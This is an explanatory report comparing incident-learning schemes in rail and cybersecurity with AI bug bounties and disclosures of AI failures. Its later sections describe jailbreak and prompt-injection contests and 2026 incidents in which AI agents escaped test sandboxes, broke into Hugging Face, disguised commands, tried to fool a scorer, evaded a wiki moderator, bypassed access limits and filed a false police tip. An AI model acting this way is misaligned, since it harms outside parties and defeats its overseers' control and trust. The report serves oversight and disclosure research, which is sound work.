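American railways copied more of the aviation model than hospitals did. An employee who has a close call, for example by driving a train past a stop signal without hitting anything, can send a report to the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). NASA receives the report and removes the employee's name. A team of workers, managers and staff from the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, then works out the causes and recommends a remedy. The railway is supposed to track the results and tell its employees. The regulator also waives some of its rules so that people can report without punishment.

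In C3RS, a neutral party receives the reports, as in ASRS, and there is a committee much like the one in an ASAP. The Federal Railroad Administration described confidential reporting and joint problem-solving as the scheme's most innovative features for the industry.

The regulator tested C3RS at one site on each of four railroads, Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the trials over 12 years, using company records, surveys and interviews.

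| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Derailments caused by human error, Site 1 | Down 41% |
| Derailments, Site 2, in periods of high use | Down 30% |
| Injuries, Site 2, in periods of high use | Down 18% |
| Sites with fewer derailments | 3 of 4 |
| Sites with fewer injuries | 1 of 4 |
| Sites with fewer disciplinary hearings | 2 of 4 |
| Sites with a better safety culture | 4 of 4 |

Derailments are a good measure because most are minor, so there are enough of them to count, and because the count comes from the railway's own records rather than from the reports that C3RS is meant to encourage. In one analysis, the researchers included derailments that cost too little to appear in the national statistics, and adjusted for the number of cars moved so that a drop in traffic would not look like an improvement in safety. They started the "after" period at the first corrective action rather than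 the first report, which makes sense because a report can't prevent derailments until someone acts on it.

The percentages compare a site with its own past, so new equipment, different managers or a change in traffic could explain some of the fall. A railway may also adopt a safety scheme after an unusually bad spell, and then derailments would probably fall anyway. The figures for Site 2 need particular caution because they cover only periods of heavy C3RS use, when managers who encouraged reporting may also have been paying more attention to safety in other ways. The regulator also paid for the evaluation of its own programme, and the transport department's research centre led the evaluation. Even so, falls in derailments at three sites are better evidence than medicine has produced.

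The results did not persuade the big freight companies. By early 2023 neither Union Pacific nor Canadian Pacific was still taking part, and most C3RS members were passenger or smaller railways. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, that February, the largest freight railways all promised to join. They then argued with the unions and the regulator over when they could still discipline workers who filed reports.

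Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, evaluated the wider scheme and sorted the railways' corrective actions by type. About 44% were administrative or organisational, 27% were symbolic (such as signs and warnings), 14% tried to change behaviour, and only 15.5% were engineering changes. A new rule or sign is cheap, but it works only if people notice and follow it, so these remedies may prevent less than their number suggests.

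Multer and colleagues also found reports with too little detail, slow processing and trouble tracking remedies. It was hard to keep reporters' identities secret at small railways. The main threats to the scheme's survival were a shortage of resources, staff turnover and managers who did not take responsibility for it. Metro-North, a commuter railway near New York, did better by putting one person in charge of C3RS and building a tool to track and analyse its data.

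At least one of the largest railways has since tried C3RS again. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) used information from the railway's safety managers, review team and documents to recommend ways to strengthen the pilot. It assesses how the company set up the scheme, so it cannot show whether derailments fell.

### An investigator for cyberattacks

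Computer security borrowed from the NTSB rather than from ASRS. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021, started work in February 2022. Its members were officials and private security experts who kept their other jobs. They chose major attacks or flaws to review, interviewed the organisations involved and published what they found.

The board completed three reviews. In the first, on the Log4j flaw, it predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. In 2023 it explained how Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, had broken into large companies with fairly simple tricks. Its 2024 report on Microsoft had the most visible effect. Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture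 was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a mistaken account of how the hackers probably got the key, and had corrected it only after the board asked repeatedly. Microsoft accepted the findings and tied part of its executives' pay to security.

So an outside investigator got a company to correct the record, which a confidential report to NASA could not have done. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, so each review depended on the cooperation of the company it was reviewing. The administration asked Congress for that power and did not get it. The board also had part-time members whose employers might compete with that company, although members were expected to step aside when they had a conflict. The president's order had named the SolarWinds attack, a Russian operation against government agencies and companies, as the board's first subject, but the board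 never reviewed it.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, and the review stopped. The order that created the board remained in force, so the board still formally existed but had no members. By contrast, Congress had made the NTSB a permanent agency with its own staff, so a cabinet department cannot end one of its investigations by dismissing a committee.

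Robert Knake, Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler argued in *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (2021) that security should learn from aviation's near-miss reporting as well as its accident investigations. For example, an employee might type a password into a fake login page, and the attack might fail only because the account also requires a physical key. A law on serious incidents is unlikely to cover this near miss, yet it shows how the trick worked and which safeguard stopped it. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack has since highlighted another advantage of ASRS that security could copy: outsiders can analyse the published reports.

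The proposal would face problems that aviation largely avoids. Companies block huge numbers of attacks every day, so a scheme that collected reports of every near miss would soon resemble England's medical database. Attackers could also read public reports and might learn which defences to work around. A useful scheme would probably collect reports of a few kinds of event, such as attacks that only the last safeguard stopped, and withhold some details until others had fixed the same weakness.

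### What the more successful copies had

C3RS, the only one of these copies with measured improvements, brought together people who could explain a close call and people who could change the railway's procedures. England's medical system mostly lacked that link. The cyber board could investigate in depth but had to rely on publicity to get anything changed. That worked on Microsoft, which had a reputation to protect and a large government business.

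Confidentiality seems necessary when reporters fear punishment, but it doesn't guarantee results. C3RS kept names secret at the freight railways too, and the railways still left. Billings's advice about consent may explain more. The freight companies were free to leave C3RS, and the Department of Homeland Security could remove all the cyber board's members. The NTSB is much harder to get rid of because it does not depend on the goodwill of the organisations it criticises to exist.

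Three fields are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially because expert analysts, independence and secure funding tend to occur together. Measurement may also explain some of the difference between rail and medicine. Derailments are much easier to count than medical errors, so hospitals may have learned more from their reports than anyone has detected.

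## What have bounties on AI models found?

In 2021 Twitter held a contest to find bias in the software it had used to crop photographs. The winner showed that the software favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned, and received $3,500. The bias wasn't a security flaw, so an ordinary bug bounty would probably have rejected the report. AI companies have since opened their own bounties, mostly for other kinds of problem.

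### Four kinds of problem

AI products can have the same security flaws as other software. Researchers at Parameter Labs found one that let an attacker read private chats, and OpenAI paid them $5,000 for it, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*.

Other problems are in the model's behavior. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many such requests, for example questions about making biological weapons.

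AI agents, which can send email, run code or buy things for a user, can also take harmful actions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. A model can also treat people unfairly or give them dangerous advice when nobody is attacking it.

Most companies have been slow to say which of these problems they want reported. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. But only three of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, and only one of the seven that mentioned false statements by a model accepted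 reports of those. In 2024, however, a few companies set prices for reports of bias or misuse.

### What the companies pay for now

OpenAI runs three bounties. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes the current rewards for ordinary security flaws. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI added a public bounty for safety problems that are not security flaws (terms in OpenAI, 2026). In July, it made its temporary bounty on biological risks permanent and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives the company's terms for jailbreaks.

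Google runs a single bounty programme for flaws in its AI products. SecurityWeek reports a top basic reward of $20,000, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports a maximum of $30,000 with bonuses.

| Programme | Target | Who may enter | Top reward | Secrecy | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Ordinary security flaws | Public | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Can allow publication | Safety problems that are not security flaws |
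| OpenAI safety | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, account abuse | Public | $7,500 | Same rules as the security bounty | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | By application | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | Anything outside its set biology challenge |
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks about biological threats | By application | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even for fixed flaws | Ordinary security flaws, which have a separate channel |
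| Google AI | Harmful actions, data leaks, model theft | Public | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Can allow publication | Jailbreaks and false statements |

The $7,500 figure comes from *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which quotes a news report. The entries on publication are based on a survey of 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

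OpenAI's highest reward for an ordinary security flaw is twice its reward for a universal jailbreak about biology and more than 13 times its top reward for an agent that does harm. Piao and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. Of 33 companies that published their rewards for AI flaws, nine paid more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, but none paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one. The difference may only reflect that companies know what a stolen database costs them, whereas much of the harm from a jailbreak would fall on other people.

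Paying for jailbreaks is fairly new. A July 2025 comparison of seven AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed only Anthropic as offering a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI opened one for GPT-5 that August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to whoever first got answers to all ten of its questions about biological and chemical dangers with one prompt. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and made any reward for partial success discretionary.

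That change matters because a malicious user with a different trick for each question gets the same answers as one with a universal jailbreak. The programmer Simon Willison complained that an early Anthropic bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because one discovery unlocks everything, but OpenAI's fixed $10,000 prize was still a good idea.

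### What hunters found when the results were public

Anthropic has published the most informative results on jailbreaks. Its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, check what users ask its Claude models and what the models reply. In a private bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a filtered model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one. But this version of the filters blocked too many harmless questions and was expensive to run.

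In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version of the system online for a week and challenged the public to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four entrants then did. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and a second borderline.

Two days into the challenge, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, and it paid the four winning entrants $55,000 in total. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, so the prizes come to about $15 an hour. That is cheap for skilled testing because, as in software bounties, nearly all participants were unpaid.

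The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the filters. But a well-funded group could work for much longer than a week and would not tell Anthropic what it found.

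Contests on agents produced far more successful attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a large contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers. Participants attacked 22 anonymized models in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. They won money for making an agent break its rules, for example by disclosing another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that every model failed in every kind of job.

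A follow-up contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), was harder. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it.

| Test | Participants | Effort | Successes | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private bounty | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Up to $15,000 offered |
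| Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | 4 entrants answered everything, 1 universally | $55,000 paid |
| Agent contest, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 | $171,800 prize pool |
| Follow-up agent contest | 464 | About 272,000 attempts | 8,648 | $40,000 prize pool |

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each agent contest. In the follow-up, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often today's agents would fail.

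The number of separate flaws is also smaller than the 8,648 or 62,000 successes. The organisers of the follow-up contest removed exact duplicates, but participants could change a few words of a successful attack and have it counted again. Much of the total came from a small number of skilled participants. A software bounty normally pays for a flaw once, however many ways there are to trigger it. With an AI model, it's often unclear whether two successful attacks exploit the same weakness.

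Participants in the follow-up contest kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate, whereas discoveries in the software bounty programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied peaked within weeks and then declined. The contest was short and nobody repaired the models during it, so participants might have run out of ideas later. But there was no sign that the few hundred people taking part were close to exhausting the ways to mislead an agent.

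### Results that stay private

OpenAI does not seem to have published any results from its biology bounties. The non-disclosure agreement for its GPT-5.5 bounty covered every prompt, answer and finding. When OpenAI doubled its reward, outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it did so because nobody had won the old one or because it had learned something useful and wanted more. Anthropic published an account of its 2025 challenge but does not seem to have released anything comparable about its current programme.

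OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six reports in total by around the middle of 2026, and the average recent payment was $250, the minimum, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post says the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's products are robust, but adds that few people may know about the bounty, or that OpenAI may be judging reports strictly to save money. OpenAI does not publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot check these explanations.

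Google had paid a total of over $430,000 for AI flaws by the time it launched its current programme, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Bounty hunters therefore found flaws that Google considered worth fixing, but the total doesn't show how serious they were.

A company can reasonably keep a working jailbreak secret, but it is much harder to justify withholding how many people tried to find one, how many succeeded and how long the company took to respond, since those figures would not help an attacker much. Anthropic published most of these figures in 2025.

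### How often does a failure have to happen?

Repeating the same steps usually reproduces a failure in ordinary software, but a language model can respond differently to the same input. A bounty on a model therefore needs a rule about how often a failure must recur. OpenAI's safety bounty requires some failures to be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

The forum post presents this as a condition for all safety reports, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to prompt injections and the theft of a user's data by an outsider. Elsewhere in the programme, OpenAI asks for "consistently reproducible" problems but makes an exception, also quoted in the post, for unreliable attacks with a high impact. For these, the hunter has to prove that the result was not a fluke.

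Even this narrower rule can exclude serious flaws. Suppose a malicious email takes over an agent once in every 1,000 runs. In a million runs, the attacker would take over about 1,000 agents, but the attack would have to succeed 500 times as often to meet the 50% requirement.

The expected harm depends on the number of runs N, the chance of failure p and the harm from each failure h:

expected harm = N × p × h.

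If each takeover costs the victim $10,000, the rare flaw does $10 million of damage in a million runs. A flaw that appears in 60% of runs but costs each victim $1 does $600,000 of damage in the same number of runs, yet it is the only one of the two that would qualify under the 50% rule.

The rule does protect OpenAI's engineers. If they test for the rare flaw 20 times, they have a 98% chance of not seeing it, and then they can't tell the report from an invented one. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Curl's experience with invented reports shows why a company would rather not promise that much work.

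But hunters can automate the repetition. A hunter could submit a record of thousands of runs with a script that repeats them, and OpenAI could require fewer failures when the possible harm is greater. Hunters might need free access to the model to afford the computing time. The exception for high-impact attacks could work this way if OpenAI applies it generously.

A percentage is also hard to apply without a stated number of runs. If an attack works half the time and an engineer tries it ten times, there is a 38% chance that it will work fewer than five times. The hunter would then lose the reward through bad luck.

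Rare jailbreaks raise a slightly different problem, because the person trying to get forbidden information can keep asking. A method that works on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once if it is tried 1,000 times. The company's best defence may be to notice the failed attempts and suspend the account. With a malicious email, the attempts can be spread across a million users, none of whom does anything suspicious.

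### Why the software model fits badly

The routine for a software flaw, in which the company reproduces it, repairs it and publishes it, runs into trouble at almost every step.

A company may be unable to patch a jailbreak. According to Piao and colleagues, Google told bug hunters that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible, and OpenAI excluded some model problems because it could not fix them directly. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which preceded its current AI programme, said more generally that the risk of misuse often comes from a useful feature, so the company has to limit the abuse without removing the feature.

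Companies can still make jailbreaks rarer. Anthropic tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a Claude model, and 86% of them worked. With the improved filters, 4.4% still worked. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7% and seemed to make the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. A company that receives a jailbreak report can measure how far it has reduced the success rate, but it usually can't mark the problem as fixed the way Google can with a flaw in YouTube.

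Severity is also hard to score. An engineer can usually work out what data an attacker could reach through a software flaw. The harm from a forbidden answer depends partly on whether it is accurate, which nobody can responsibly test by following the instructions. It also depends on whether the answer adds anything to what a search engine would find and whether the reader could act on it.

For its public challenge, Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards and judge whether enough of the detail matched. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on one question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all gradings would have come out differently on a second try. Anthropic decides what counts as enough detail, and in its current bounty it sets rewards at its "sole criteria and discretion".

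One flaw may also affect several companies' products. In the 2025 agent contest, attacks that beat the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. If a hunter reports such an attack to only one developer, the other developers' customers remain exposed unless that developer passes on the warning, which it may not want to do because it would be helping its competitors.

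The contest organisers dealt with this by dividing up the data. They gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on openly available ones, and gave all the data to AISI and its American counterpart. They published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, but not on any of the closed models they tested. This was a sensible compromise for the closed models, but it left Qwen's users without similar protection.

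Finally, the proof that a jailbreak works may itself be dangerous, because a hunter has to produce the answer that the model should have withheld. Anthropic and OpenAI limit the risk by choosing the questions, admitting only approved people and forbidding publication. When the evidence is an image of child sexual abuse, even possessing it can be a crime, and *FLARE-AI* found that few reporting systems warn people about this.

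These differences weaken the case for publishing every jailbreak after 90 days, as Project Zero does with software flaws. A method that Anthropic has blocked might still work on another company's model. But Anthropic forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks, and indefinite secrecy removes the pressure that a deadline creates. A deadline for disclosing that a problem exists and how the company responded, without the method, would keep some of that pressure.

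### One report for several companies

Someone who finds a flaw in several models has to work out which companies to tell and fill in a different form for each. In the *FLARE-AI* survey, forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw might affect them all.

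In response, Longpre and colleagues built a system that lets a person send one report to many recipients. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow, and the third question is there to steer people away from submitting illegal images. Six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. These include the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, which developers often need but most forms don't have separate fields for.

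The software then suggests who should receive the report, such as the model's developer, CERT/CC or a public incident database, and the reporter chooses. By default, it does not store a central copy, which avoids creating a large collection of unfixed flaws that someone could steal. But this also means that no organization automatically sees the pattern across all reports.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a more active intermediary. Disclosure centres would label each report by model and type of harm, and companies and government agencies would subscribe to the labels that concern them. A company could then learn of a flaw even if the reporter had not thought to send it the report.

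Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several of the organisations that advised them have committed to connecting to the system. This means agreeing to receive reports, but it doesn't oblige a company to repair flaws or tell its rivals about them. The researchers tried prototypes with people who had found real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

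### Protecting people who test models

Under an ordinary safe harbour, a company promises not to sue testers, but an AI company can also stop their research by closing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, without warning or explanation after he showed that its image generator could produce images very close to existing films.

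The paper therefore proposes that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research into any model behaviour that a company's rules forbid, including bias and jailbreaks as well as security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account. In return, researchers would follow much the same rules as people who test ordinary software, usually keeping a flaw confidential for 90 days.

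A criminal can claim to be a researcher. To address this, the paper suggests that universities or non-profits could approve people in advance and take responsibility for their accounts, or that a company could suspend accounts first and offer a prompt, transparent appeal. Approval in advance seems better suited to research on biological weapons, where a mistake could do serious harm. For research on bias, an appeal would usually be enough, and it wouldn't exclude people who lack a university's backing.

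The paper also objects to policies that let the company alone decide whether someone acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's did at the time. A researcher whose findings embarrass the company has little reason to trust it to decide fairly. No company can protect a tester from criminal charges, so the paper calls for clear government guidance on research that involves illegal material.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour to research on model safety, though according to the paper the scope remained somewhat unclear. OpenAI's bounty rules as of July 2024 protected research on how its models behave but paid for it only in very limited cases. Anthropic now gives accepted bounty participants free access to a version of its latest model for authorised testing, which solves much of the account problem for them.

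Piao and colleagues found that only 48 of the 264 companies had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Of those policies, 67% included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. But a safe harbour may cover only ordinary security research, so somebody who wants to repeat Twitter's 2021 experiment on a current model may still have to read the terms carefully and risk losing their account.

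## How have failures at AI companies come to light?

The main AI failures of 2026 happened while AI companies were training or testing their own agents, which strayed into other people's computers and websites. Nobody was attacking the products, which is what a bounty pays outsiders to do. Most of these failures were control incidents, in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits or oversight.

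| Case | Event (2026) | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | July | — | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | 24 May–2 July | Moderator on 2 June, outside researchers in late August | None reported | 4 September |
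| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but agents could fetch software packages through a program called Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to get online and then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They got in with login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed.

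Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach. It cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach, and published a warning three days later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face had worked out that the attacker was an AI agent, but not whose agent it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

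Two days later, OpenAI's security software flagged strange activity in the company's research systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's site. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. The two companies compared their findings and realised on 20 July that they were probably investigating the same attack.

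OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem for almost eight weeks. In May agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and by 26 May they were using it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June security software raised an alert, which responders traced to a test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the flaw it had found and told the software's maker. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

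At that point, OpenAI says, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. As at Davis-Besse, someone had seen the hazard, but the warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

OpenAI says its automated monitor for internal coding agents flagged every problem that staff had reported, and some they had missed. But before July, the company used this kind of monitoring mainly for coding, not research tests. It has since extended the monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

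That may be true, but the alert of 27 June also arrived in time, so a change in what staff do with alerts may matter more. OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Previously, the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

### What METR could investigate

OpenAI invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI asked them back twice and gave them more data. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

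OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved success. But the agents assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a code, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

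The difference affects what a developer should fix. Hiding the answers better might be enough if agents want the answers, but if they are trying to pass impossible tasks, the developer should also find and remove those tasks. An impossible task had already led an agent to attack Artifactory on 8 May.

OpenAI decided what METR could examine. METR says the period open to it was 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which covers virtually all the transcripts METR read. Both periods exclude the warnings in May, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the early signs, which is probably the part other companies could learn most from.

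OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because the transcripts were so long, METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and it says these agents were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of the commands they ran.

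METR acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this, because it can investigate an air crash without an invitation from the airline.

### A volunteer's wiki fills with messages

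DSEWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May, OpenAI agents working on timed web searches found that they could write to it, although their environment was supposed to let them only read the internet.

According to Willison's timeline, the agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting them as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies whose names began with "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July.

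The moderator found the problem within nine days but could not tell that it was an AI failure, or whose. The public learned this much later. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, told Reuters that they found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents. They and two colleagues published their findings on 4 September.

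Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the researchers found about 17,000 on the wiki and 18,000 posts on all the sites they examined.

OpenAI already knew about the wiki and had chosen not to disclose it. The company later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has denied that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

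The first reason is understandable, since anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents did not have to break in. But the agents had got around a limit that OpenAI set, and a stranger had to clean up after them. A company that reports only security breaches will leave out cases like this one, however serious the loss of control.

Other people then began searching. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California non-profit, told Reuters that he had counted 18 more sites that the agents used between May and July. The original researchers added 10 sites to their report. Volunteers who call themselves Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). These lists may overlap, and many of the volunteers' finds have not been confirmed or traced to a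 company. Outsiders can read what an agent posted, but usually only the company that ran the agent has the logs to show where the post came from.

### What Anthropic found in its logs

In July Anthropic began reviewing records of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models were supposed to have no internet access. It found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

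Anthropic then widened the review to tests that use real websites, to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to its staff's own use of Claude, as ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes. It published the results on 9 October in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The cases are of four kinds:

- Claude exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server. In one case a university's online analysis tool returned an error, so the model found a flaw in the site and ran its calculation there.
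- It submitted forms on real websites. One model was told to fill in a form without sending it, but wrongly expected another confirmation page and pressed the button.
- It got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web tool.

Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than its earlier breaches and says they did very little harm. Some involved American government websites. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Claude submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which did not process them.

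The false tip came from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The instructions were therefore part of the hazard, and anyone who read them with police websites in mind could have spotted it.

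The police department's website classed the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later and, according to the police, told them nine days after that. ITmedia dates the notice a day later, on 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes a police statement calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nearly all of the delay was in detection, so checking the logs each week could have shortened it by two months, while a strict deadline for notifying victims would have shortened it by a few days at most.

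Anthropic has suspended internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work, according to ITmedia. On the day it published, the White House said it now required AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents.

### Who noticed first?

Hugging Face discovered its own break-in. Anthropic found its breaches and the false tip by reviewing old logs. A moderator noticed the posts on the German wiki, OpenAI learned of them at some point but did not disclose them, and outside researchers made them public. Live monitoring did not lead a company to stop the activity before it reached someone else's website or servers in any of the four cases.

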